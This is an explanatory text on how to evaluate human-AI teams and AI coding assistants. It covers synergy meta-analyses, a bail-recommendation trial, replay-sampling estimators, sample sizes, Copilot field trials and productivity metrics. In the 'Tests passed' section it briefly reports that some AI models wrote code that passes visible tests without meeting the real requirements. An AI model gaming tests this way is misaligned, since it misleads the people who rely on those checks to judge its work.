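A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI than chatbots. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

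The second average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, a 2026 paper on the conditions for synergy, cites a mathematical result that helps explain why outperforming both partners is hard. Synergy is generally impossible if the rule for combining the two answers uses only each partner's overall accuracy. Someone has to know who is more likely to be right in a given case, as the loan officer did with her self-employed applicants.

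Uplift, by contrast, was larger when the AI was the stronger partner, in both the 2024 results and the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues. This makes sense, because a weak adviser has little to offer an expert. As models improve, an evaluator who measures only Δ_H may therefore report growing success while the person's contribution shrinks or turns negative.

The kind of task mattered too. Teams fell short of the better partner by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose from a fixed set of options, but beat it by 0.19 when people created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

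These averages mostly describe systems in which the AI gives its input and a person then makes the final decision. More than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis worked this way, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The 2026 update found higher augmentation and synergy in experiments with some division of labour, but those experiments may also have differed in other ways. A negative Δ_A is therefore sometimes a reason to try reorganising the work before removing the person.

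The published uplift figures may also be somewhat too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. There was no significant sign of this in the comparison with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that many researchers and journals are implicitly interested in whether AI helps people, so disappointing results on that question may be the ones that go unpublished.

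### When nobody can run the AI alone

Evaluators can't observe the AI-alone result for work that nobody would let an AI do by itself. They may also be unable to tell whether the person's own decision was right. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that faced both problems. After an arrest, a judge there chooses between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail. A simple algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, scores the arrested person's risk from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

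A signature bond counts as a mistake if the person then misses court or commits a new crime, and cash bail counts as one if the person would have done neither on a signature bond. The researchers could count only the first kind of mistake, because once a judge requires cash bail, nobody can see what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment solves this for Δ_H. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without recommendations, 550 people receive a signature bond and behave well. With recommendations, only 500 do. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well on a signature bond. The judge who saw the recommendations must therefore have demanded cash from about 50 more of them. We can make the comparison from this difference alone, without knowing the total number of unnecessary demands in either group.

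Δ_A is harder to estimate because no group had the algorithm deciding alone. Only the cases where the judge and the algorithm disagree matter, since they make the same mistakes when they agree. In the 943 cases where the judge saw no recommendation, they disagreed about 30% of the time. In 20.7% of cases, the judge gave a signature bond where the algorithm would have demanded cash, so the person's later behaviour shows which was right. In another 9.4%, the judge demanded cash and the algorithm would not have, so the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. An evaluator can get a best and worst case for the algorithm by assuming first that it was right in all of those cases, then that it was wrong in all of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues use data from both groups to make this range as narrow as possible.

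The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The algorithm alone tended to do worse than the judge, significantly so for missed court dates and new violent crimes. It was especially likely to demand cash from people who would have behaved well. A large language model also did worse than the judge when the researchers analysed its decisions in the same way. Unlike the melanoma study's results, these give no performance reason to replace the judge and little reason to keep the AI.

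The results come from interim data, and the simple error rate treats an unnecessary demand for cash and a missed crime as equally bad. The method allows other weights, and whether the recommendations help can depend on which weight the evaluator chooses.

### Replaying a sample of tasks

Organisations that already use a coding agent or a diagnostic model see only the team's result, but they can usually pay to obtain both baselines. They might pay a senior engineer to redo a task without the agent to learn how the person would have done alone, and they have to run the agent again to learn how it would have done alone. Khosravi and Huo call these extra runs replays. Their method, TEAM-DESIGN, sets the probability of replaying each task when the budget doesn't cover replaying every task.

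The evaluator starts with a pilot, a small separate set of tasks done by the person alone, the AI alone and the team. The pilot gives rough estimates of Δ_H and Δ_A. The evaluator also uses it to train a predictor for each baseline, which uses information the organisation already records, such as failed tests or running time, to estimate how well the person or the AI would do alone. The predictors' errors show which kinds of task have results that are hard to predict.

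Each remaining task then gets two replay probabilities, one for each baseline. For baseline *j*, which is either the person or the AI, the probability is

q_j = √(λ_j × s_j / (η × d_j² × c_j))

with a small minimum and a maximum of 1. Here s_j is the predictor's average squared error on tasks of this kind, c_j is the cost of a replay, and d_j is the distance between the estimated gain and its threshold. A small constant keeps d_j away from zero, so that one noisy estimate can't take the whole budget. The method chooses λ_j to balance the two comparisons and η to keep spending within the budget. A task is more likely to get a replay if its baseline is hard to predict, cheap to rerun, or part of the comparison that the team is closer to failing.

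Next, the evaluator draws the replays at random and estimates the gain on every task, including those without a replay:

estimated gain = T − m − (R/q) × (Y − m)

The predicted baseline is m and the actual one is Y. R is 1 if the evaluator replays the task and 0 otherwise. If nobody replays the task, the evaluator uses the prediction alone. If the task is replayed, the evaluator corrects the prediction using the difference Y − m. Dividing this difference by q, the probability of a replay, makes the correction also account for similar tasks that nobody replayed.

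Suppose a team solves a task (T = 1), the predictor gives the person a 60% chance of solving it alone, and q is 0.2. Without a replay, the estimated gain is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the person fails in a replay, the estimate becomes 0.4 + 5 × 0.6 = 3.4. If the person succeeds, it becomes 0.4 − 5 × 0.4 = −1.6. No single task can have a gain of 3.4, but the estimates average to the true gain over many tasks. If people solve half of such tasks alone, that average is 0.5, even though the prediction was ten percentage points too high.

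Finally, the evaluator averages the estimates for each baseline and subtracts 1.645 standard errors to get a cautious lower bound. The team passes only if both lower bounds exceed their thresholds. If one of the true gains is too small, its lower bound will still exceed its threshold by chance at most about 5% of the time, so the team will wrongly pass no more often than that. A poor pilot makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them. In simulations where the team was no better than the person alone, Khosravi and Huo gave the method misleading pilot data, and it passed the team in 3.7% of runs.

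They also simulated teams that really beat both baselines and counted how often each method detected this. Neyman allocation is an older and simpler method that replays more where results are uncertain and cheap to obtain, regardless of how close each gain is to its threshold. Uniform replay gives every task the same probability of being replayed or, in the last row, splits the money equally between the two baselines.

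| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman allocation | Uniform replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison much harder | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both equally hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| Person's replay costs five times the AI's | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

TEAM-DESIGN performs worse than both simpler methods when the comparisons are equally hard. Most of the gap comes from noise in the pilot, which leads the method to favour one comparison for no good reason. The same formula reached 44.3% when it used the true gains instead of the pilot's estimates.

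The pilot is also expensive. These simulations used 500 pilot tasks, which required 1,000 extra runs by the person or the AI alone, on top of the budget of about 1,200 replays among 3,000 further tasks. Uniform replay doesn't need a pilot to set its probabilities, so in practice an evaluator could spend some of the pilot money on more replays.

Khosravi and Huo then tested the method on data that kept the structure of the real X-ray data but had the averages shifted so that the team narrowly beat the model. With a fifth of the budget needed for full replay, TEAM-DESIGN's typical error on the harder comparison was 0.0104, against 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. The team's lead over the model was only about 0.01, so TEAM-DESIGN's estimate was still too noisy to settle whether the team was better, and it did not pass the team more often than Neyman allocation did. The method seems most useful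 when an evaluator already has reason to expect one comparison to be much closer than the other and can run enough replays to resolve it.

### How many tasks are enough

Khosravi and Huo also give a formula for the number of tasks. For the harder of the two comparisons,

n ≥ (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / (Δ − δ)²

where σ² is the variance of the estimated gain from one task, and Δ − δ is the distance between the true gain and its threshold. The value of z₁ depends on the error rate that the evaluator will accept, and is 1.645 for 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gain. To have an 80% chance of passing both comparisons, the evaluator aims for 90% on each, because two 10% risks of failure add up to at most 20%. That makes z₂ 1.282.

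Take a variance of 0.25, a gain of 0.05 and a threshold of zero. A variance of about 0.25 would arise if, in every 100 tasks, the team succeeded on 15 where the baseline failed and failed on 10 where the baseline succeeded. The formula gives

(1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 857 tasks

if the evaluator replays every task both ways. At half an hour each, the human-only replays would take more than 400 hours.

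Small gains take many tasks to confirm, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the gain and the threshold. If the gain is 0.025 and the threshold is zero, the evaluator needs about 3,400 tasks. If the gain is 0.05 but the organisation requires an improvement of at least 0.02, the evaluator needs about 2,400.

Replaying only some tasks raises the variance, but it can still save money. Suppose the predictor's average squared error is 0.2 and the evaluator replays a fifth of the tasks for this baseline. The variance rises from 0.25 to 1.05, and the required number of tasks rises from 857 to about 3,600. Only about 720 of those need a replay, and the team would have done the other tasks anyway.

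The formula is an approximation for large samples, and it treats the tasks as independent. If ten programmers do all 857 tasks, each programmer's habits affect many results, so the evaluator needs more data. Khosravi and Huo allowed for this in the medical reanalysis by grouping the reads by clinician when they calculated standard errors.

### Comparing one assistant with another

Comparing two assistants usually takes more data than comparing one assistant with no assistant, because the difference is smaller. If one assistant raises people's success rate by 10 points and another raises it by 15, the evaluator has to detect a gap of 5 points. At the same variance, that takes four times as many tasks as detecting the first assistant's 10-point uplift.

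*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) made all three comparisons in a single trial. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on a financial expansion or evaluating a vendor's contract. The trial randomly assigned each participant either no AI or one of thirteen language models. Experienced professionals graded the work out of 7, and a grade of 5 or more doubled the $15 payment.

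Merali compared quality on the tasks that needed only analysis and writing. People without AI averaged 3.52 and people using a model averaged 4.34, so the models helped. When the models worked alone, their grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to build the model. But people using the models averaged about 4.3 whichever one they had.

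Whether users improved the work therefore depended on the model. The weaker models scored between about 3.3 and 3.7 alone, and their users raised the grade by at least half a point. The strongest models scored between about 5 and 6 alone, and their users lowered the grade by roughly a point. A company that compared only the strongest model's users with unaided staff would have found that the model helped, but missed that using its draft unchanged would have helped more.

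Merali concludes that users limit the quality they get from a strong model. The trial supports this only for tasks of less than an hour, done in a chat window, with a bonus that didn't increase above a grade of 5. The participants therefore had little financial reason to perfect work they already thought good enough. Splitting 500 people evenly across thirteen models and a control group would also leave only about 36 in each group, too few to detect moderate differences between two particular models.

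Newer models seemed to save time, with each year of model progress associated with an 8% reduction in the time per task. However, Merali assigns the control group, which had no AI, a model release date of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as if they had used the oldest model. The 8% may therefore partly reflect the benefit of having any model at all. Merali also attributes 56% of the time saving to increased compute, but the effect of compute on its own was not statistically significant.

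*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier trial of 300 professional translators, did find that quality improved with the model. Merali again assigned people to one of thirteen models or a control group. Each tenfold increase in compute raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and speed by 12.3%. The flat grades in the later trial therefore don't reflect a general rule about people using AI. Gains were four times larger for less skilled translators, so a company that tests two assistants on its best staff may underestimate how much the choice matters to everyone else.

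### The user's part in the result

Two people with the same assistant can get very different results, and the stronger one working alone need not be the stronger one with AI. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, measured these two skills separately, using data on 667 people from an existing human-AI benchmark. They adapted item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

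P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance. This prevents a person who happened to get hard questions from looking less able than one who got easy ones.

In addition to θ, Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability to work with AI, κ, and the AI's own ability. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, a 2026 paper that discusses their results, reports that treating θ and κ as different abilities predicted people's answers better than treating them as one, with an improvement about five times its standard error. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B by 23, so most of the benefit came from having an assistant at all rather than from which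 one people had.

People with a better theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and think, did better when working with the AI but not when working alone. One plausible reason is that they noticed what information the chatbot lacked and provided it, which many users in the medical trial failed to do. But the study measured this trait without changing it, so it doesn't show that training people in perspective-taking would improve their results.

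The separate abilities also help with a weakness of Δ_H. As *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* points out, comparing people with and without AI can't show what kind of gain occurred. Someone who copies every answer from a good model has a high uplift but contributes nothing. If most of Riedl and Weidmann's users had done this, their gains on questions the AI could solve should have been only weakly correlated with their gains on questions it couldn't. The correlation was 0.80, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.96, which suggests that some users were better at getting useful help from a model even when it couldn't supply the answer.

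An evaluator comparing two assistants therefore can't rely on a pretest without AI to check that the groups are equally capable. The groups could have the same average θ while one had a higher average κ, which would make its assistant look better than it is. Random assignment evens this out in a large trial but not reliably in groups of 36. The evaluator can give everyone some practice tasks with the same third assistant and adjust for the results. Alternatively, each person can use both assistants on different tasks in random order, so that the same people's skill affects both assistants' results.

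## Choosing the tasks and the measure of success

After choosing a baseline, the evaluator has to decide what tasks people will do in the study and how to measure success. These decisions can affect the result as much as the baseline does. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and developers' productivity and found 187 different measures, with a single study typically using five. Two sound studies of the same assistant can therefore report very different effects.

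### Set tasks

The simplest design gives everyone the same task. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and randomly assigned 45 of them to use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types. Everyone had to write a toy web server, a program that reads a request for a page and returns the page or an error. Success meant passing twelve automatic tests, which participants could read but not change. The clock started when a participant received the starter files and stopped when a version passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $20 to $160, depending on speed.

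People who finished took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 minutes without it. A standard way to express this is

change in completion time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

which gives −56%. A negative value means that AI saved time. The 95% confidence interval for the saving runs from 21% to 89%, so the trial is good evidence of a saving but poor evidence of its size.

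The task probably suited the assistant. The instructions were complete, the problem was a common one, and nobody had to understand existing code or maintain the new code afterwards. Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, started from that task and designed one closer to ordinary work at Google. They gave 96 Google engineers an unfinished code change of ten files and 474 lines, and asked them to add a service that records messages in the company's internal storage. The engineers had to navigate unfamiliar code, edit it, update the test files and get all the tests to pass. The half randomly assigned to use AI took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the 114 minutes the others took.

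The better-known figure of 21% comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between the engineers. It uses the logarithm of time, which stops a few very slow people from dominating the average. The model's estimate for AI was −0.24, which means 21% less time, since e^(−0.24) is 0.79. The confidence interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so the adjusted result could be due to chance. The adjustment mattered because 44% of the AI group normally coded for at least five hours a day, against 28% of the control group. These heavy coders took about a third less time than other engineers, so some of the unadjusted saving may have come from the AI group having more of them.

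Both trials were randomised, but they are now dated because their tools mostly completed or edited short stretches of code. Paradis and colleagues think they found a smaller time saving mainly because they studied Google employees instead of freelancers. They may be right, but the people, the task and the tool all differed between the trials, so comparing the results can't separate the effects of each. To measure how much the task matters, an evaluator has to vary it within one study.

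### Counting output at work

In a field trial, people do their own work and researchers count what they produce. For programmers, they usually count pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that a colleague normally reviews before someone merges them. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed three randomised field experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in all. The companies offered Copilot to randomly chosen developers or teams first and to the rest later.

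Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of the treatment group signed up in the first two weeks, and it took reminder emails months later to raise that to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who used Copilot because they had been offered it. In its simplest form, the calculation is

effect of use = difference in output between the groups ÷ difference in the share who use the tool

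If the treatment group produces 8% more, and 40% of its members use the tool while nobody in the control group does, the effect of use is 20%. This assumes that the offer changes nothing for people who ignore it. A manager deciding whether to buy licences may care more about the 8%, because some staff will ignore the tool too.

Across the three companies, Copilot raised weekly pull requests among its users by 26%, with a confidence interval from about 6% to 46%. The estimates for the individual companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. The estimates were noisy even with thousands of developers because most weekly counts were zero. At Accenture, a developer completed a pull request in only 13% of weeks.

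Gains in output and savings in time are on different scales. If people complete 26% more tasks in the same hours, each task takes 1/1.26 as long, or about 21% less time. That is close to the Google estimate but far from the 56% reduction that Peng and colleagues found on the toy web server, even though they tested the same assistant at nearly the same time. The conversion is valid only if a pull request contains the same amount of work with and without AI. A field trial doesn't guarantee this, because people with an assistant may take on different work or divide it differently. METR's 2025 trial dealt with this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

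Later randomised field experiments have had mixed results. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft, notes that some found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found a significant rise.

### When counts rise faster than results

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

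This study was not randomised. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters had already been far more productive than their coworkers. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output with their own output in earlier months, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that output at the April 2026 level of AI use was 1.46 times the earlier output. The estimated average increase at adoption fell to about 14% or 18% under two other methods, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

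The researchers found little sign that people had split their work into smaller pieces, which a target like this encourages. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. Features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. However, AI can produce long code as easily as short code, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. They acknowledge that their checks "do not show the value of the added code".

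A merged pull request was also weaker evidence in 2026 than in 2024 that a colleague had examined the work. From early in the study to its end, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers covered most of the pull requests that no person reviewed.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked further along the same chain, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. This study wasn't randomised either. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the estimated combined effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete,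 agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work unattended. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A company could pick any row and call it the productivity gain. Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking numbers by human bottlenecks, since people still have to review code, combine it and decide when to release it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code is a poor replacement for human effort at the next stage. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, the standard formula is

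Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort and Y is what comes out. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity: (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If it rises tenfold, output rises by 26%, and no further amount of code can raise it noticeably more. The equal weights are an invented simplification, but any weights produce a ceiling of this kind.

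The studies so far differ both in what they counted and in how strongly they support a claim about cause:

| Study | Randomised? | Outcome | Estimate with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Yes | Time on a set task | −56% |
| Paradis and colleagues | Yes | Time on a set task | −21%, could be chance |
| Cui and colleagues | Yes | Pull requests per week | +26% |
| He and colleagues | No | Pull requests per month | +46% |
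| Demirer and colleagues | No | Commits | +180% |
| Demirer and colleagues | No | Releases | +30% |

He and colleagues also offer some evidence on the choice of tasks, because the developers they studied worked on both old and new code. Adopting AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. A trial that used only new projects would have made the tools look much better than one that used only old projects. An evaluator can avoid this bias by drawing tasks at random from the work people have waiting, with old and new code in their usual proportions.

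The length of the study also matters. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about twice the earlier level after nine months. A short trial would have measured only the initial rise. But practice may not explain all of the later growth, because the tools improved over the same months and productive developers may have used them more.

### Time

Time is a sensitive measure because every finished task provides a number, whereas a pass mark only sorts people into two groups. But an evaluator can easily stop the clock too early, when the programmer submits the code, and leave out the work that the code creates for others. In He and colleagues' data, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month, after adjusting for size. The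 labelled ones may have been harder in ways the data don't show. Still, an evaluator can easily keep timing until someone accepts the work, and add the time that reviewers spend on it and that anyone later spends repairing it.

Studies should also record the time a person spends working on a task separately from the elapsed time. A programmer who waits twenty minutes for an agent may be reading its output, answering email or working on a different task with another agent. Her employer cares about her working time, while a customer waiting for a repair cares about the elapsed time.

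People who never finish cause a less obvious distortion. In the web-server trial, 35 people in each group finished, while ten dropped out of the AI group and fifteen out of the control group. The trial assigned Copilot at random, but comparing only the people who finished can introduce a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people compared differ systematically from those left out. For example, if an assistant enables three struggling programmers to finish in 200 minutes when they would otherwise have given up, it has helped them, but their times raise the AI group's average. If more than half of each group finishes, the evaluator can compare medians instead, treating everyone who dropped out as slower than everyone who finished.

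Timing the tasks is also worth the trouble because people are poor judges of their own speed. Peng's participants estimated that Copilot increased their productivity by 35% on average, well below the measured gain.

### Tests passed

Automatic tests take little effort to run and apply the same standard to everyone, but they check only what their author thought of. Participants who can read the tests, as they could in the web-server trial, may write code that passes them but meets few other requirements, particularly when paid for speed. An assistant may do the same, as Wen and colleagues' models did.

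The usual remedy is a hidden set of tests, as in the RealHumanEval coding study. Someone other than the participants should write the tests from the task description before the trial starts. The evaluator can then try them on several correct solutions that work in different ways, and on some with deliberate faults. If the tests reject a correct solution or accept a faulty one, the evaluator needs to fix them before anyone takes part.

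The result also depends on how the evaluator counts attempts. At Accenture, Copilot users ran 92% more builds (a build turns written code into a working program), but their build success rate fell by 17%. Together, these figures suggest very roughly 60% more successful builds, so Copilot would look good by the number of successes but bad by the success rate. Cui and colleagues suggest that some developers may have been accepting Copilot's suggestions and then running a build to see whether they worked. This could be a sensible way to use a fast assistant or a sign of careless work, and an evaluator can't tell which from the build records. A better measure is whether the final code for each task passes, together with the time spent on the task.

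Changes in volume can mislead in the same way after the work is finished. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, which undo an earlier change, and about 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The revert rate therefore fell even though there were more reverts, so an evaluator needs both the rate and the count.

### Graded quality

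Tests can't easily check whether code is readable, whether a report answers the question, or whether a letter has the right tone. For these, the evaluator needs expert graders, preferably blind to whose work they are judging and whether AI was involved.

Ordinary workplace approval is a poor measure of success. In the Microsoft experiment, the share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about 10% among Copilot users, which Cui and colleagues cautiously read as a good sign. But reviewers may know the author and have a queue to get through. In He and colleagues' study, reviewers with twice the load mostly added approvals without comments.

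Hiding the group labels is often not enough, since graders may recognise an assistant's phrasing or layout. The evaluator can put all submissions into one format, mix the groups in every batch, and ask the graders to guess which pieces involved AI. If they guess much better than chance, the grades may reflect their opinion of AI. Graders can also give fluent writing higher marks than its content deserves, so it helps to include a few polished pieces with known errors and see whether the graders find them.

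Grades are also less consistent than they look. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of submissions and agree on 74% of them. If they were passing work at random, they would still agree on 68%, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Their agreement beyond chance is

(0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.19

where 1 would be perfect. With agreement that low, the evaluator should write clearer marking criteria before collecting more grades.

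A more direct way to check the quality of code is to give it to other programmers and time how long they take to extend it. An experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, had developers build on code written with AI help and found no maintainability penalty. This method is expensive because every task needs a second programmer, but it measures work that falls on later programmers rather than the first.

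### Value delivered

People write software to be used, so usage seems to be the best outcome to measure. Demirer and colleagues counted new applications in four large online marketplaces and found a broad increase since mid-2025, although it varied between marketplaces. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and a larger share of new applications failed to find even a modest audience.

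Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that these figures can't show whether the additional applications were poor or people just hadn't found them yet. A game can also fail because a better one came out that week. The closer a measure comes to value, the more it depends on things the assistant didn't affect, and the longer the evaluator has to wait for it. Value is also hard to attribute to individuals when twenty people contribute to one release, so the evaluator may have to randomise whole teams or products, which leaves far fewer units to compare.

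A more practical way to measure each task's value is to ask the person who requested the change, a month later, whether it solved the problem and whether they still use it. They should not know how the change was made. The evaluator should ask about every task on the original list, including those that nobody finished, because otherwise a team could score well by completing only the easy requests. The evaluation should also include costs. At He and colleagues' company, spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

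### An endpoint that people can reach

Even a valid and important outcome can reveal almost nothing if too few people achieve it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three difficult tasks. Only 4 of the 77 people with language models completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

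One more success in the AI group would have made the two groups' results nearly equal. The confidence interval includes anything from people with the models succeeding about a quarter as often as the others to succeeding 2.6 times as often. The trial therefore can't rule out that the models greatly raised or seriously lowered the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without. Given the rate they saw without the models, they calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

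The researchers learned more from tracking how far people got. Participants with the models were ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and the statistical estimates favoured them on all four tasks that the researchers broke into steps. The one exception was the final step of a task, so progress through the early steps doesn't guarantee finishing. An evaluator who uses partial credit should define the steps before seeing any results and give the last ones enough weight.

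The opposite problem arises when nearly everyone succeeds. In the Google trial, 93 of the 96 engineers finished, so comparing completion rates could hardly have shown an effect of AI, and time was the better outcome to measure. A pilot with people like the intended participants shows which problem to expect. Pilots can mislead too, as Hong's did, so it is safer to plan for a success rate well below the one experts predict.

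### Results after the help is removed

All of these outcomes describe work done while the assistant is available, so they don't show what people can do without it afterwards. This matters for anyone who is supposed to learn from the work, such as the programmers learning a new library (a package of ready-made code) in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) or the school pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study (2025). It also matters for experienced staff who have to check an assistant's output. Research cited by He and colleagues found that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of their own code, and the company they studied was relying on a limited number of people to review twice as much code.

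An evaluator can measure an assistant's effect on unaided skill with a post-test. People are randomly assigned to practise with or without the assistant, and then everyone takes the same test without it. Suppose the AI group solves 90% of the practice exercises and the control group solves 60%, but on the post-test the AI group scores 55% and the control group 65%. The assistant would have raised performance during practice by 30 percentage points but lowered unaided performance by 10, helping people with today's work while leaving them less able to do it themselves. Both effects could also be positive, for instance if the assistant explained each mistake instead of correcting it.

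The post-test needs new problems that use the same skills, because someone who repeats a practice exercise may only be remembering the answer. A test on the same day measures what people have just learned, so a second test some weeks later is useful for measuring what they retain. A test before practice makes the estimate more precise by accounting for what people already knew. Everyone who started should take the final test, including those who gave up during practice.

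The evaluator also has to decide whether to give both groups the same number of exercises or the same amount of time. If both groups do ten exercises, the AI group may finish in half the time and learn less because it practised less. If both practise for an hour, the AI group may get through twice as many exercises. A school with lessons of fixed length would keep the time equal, and an employer with a fixed list of jobs would give both groups the same jobs.

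People who practise with an assistant may also get better at using it. A second post-test, in which everyone has the assistant, can detect this. If the AI group does worse alone but better with the assistant, its members have learned to use the assistant but are weaker in the underlying skill. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how often they will have to work without the assistant or notice its mistakes.

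### A worked example

A company that sells payroll software might want to know whether a coding assistant would help its programmers fix bugs in its code, most of which is old. The assistant's vendor might report that customers merge 60% more pull requests, but the company wants correct fixes that take less of its staff's time, not more pull requests for their own sake.

The researchers take the tasks from the next few months of fault reports and write down what each repair must do before randomly deciding whether the programmer may use the assistant. They include the awkward reports from the oldest code, because those make up most of the work. A small pilot shows that programmers finish nearly every repair within two days, so repair time would be a good measure of success and completion a poor one.

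The main outcome is the total staff time per repair. This includes writing the code, reviewing it and any rework in the following thirty days. A repair counts as finished when it passes hidden tests and a colleague accepts it. The trial might give these averages:

| Hours per repair | AI disallowed | AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Review | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Rework | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.8 | 3.4 |

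Completion time falls by 33% for writing alone and by 11% for the whole job. At $75 an hour, the 0.4 hours saved are worth $30 per repair. If the assistant costs $12 per repair and the quality is the same, the company keeps $18.

For payroll, quality mostly means paying people the right amount. The company runs last year's payrolls through each repaired version and counts the payslips that differ when they shouldn't. These differences are closely related to the harm the company fears, and they happen often enough to measure, whereas serious errors might affect one repair in several hundred, too few for the trial to detect a change. A senior programmer also grades a random sample of the repairs without knowing which ones involved the assistant.

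The company still logs pull requests, lines of code and accepted suggestions, but only to help explain the result. Its few trainees will one day review other people's repairs, so every three months it gives them a fault to diagnose unaided. It has too few trainees to estimate an effect on skill, but if one of them couldn't follow the code, that would be reason enough to change how trainees use the assistant.

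Before the first repair, the company writes down its rule for buying the assistant. Total staff time must fall by at least 5%, the whole confidence interval for the change must be below zero, and the number of unexplained payslip differences must not rise by more than a stated margin. If writing gets much faster but total staff time barely changes, the company won't buy the assistant yet and, based on the table, will look at review first.

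## Randomising access to AI: METR's 2025 developer trial

The 2025 trial by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) worked much like the payroll company's. Programmers first listed real jobs, and METR then randomly chose which ones they could do with AI. METR ran the trial partly because AI that greatly speeds up programmers might also speed up AI research, and partly because benchmark tasks leave out much of what makes real software work difficult.

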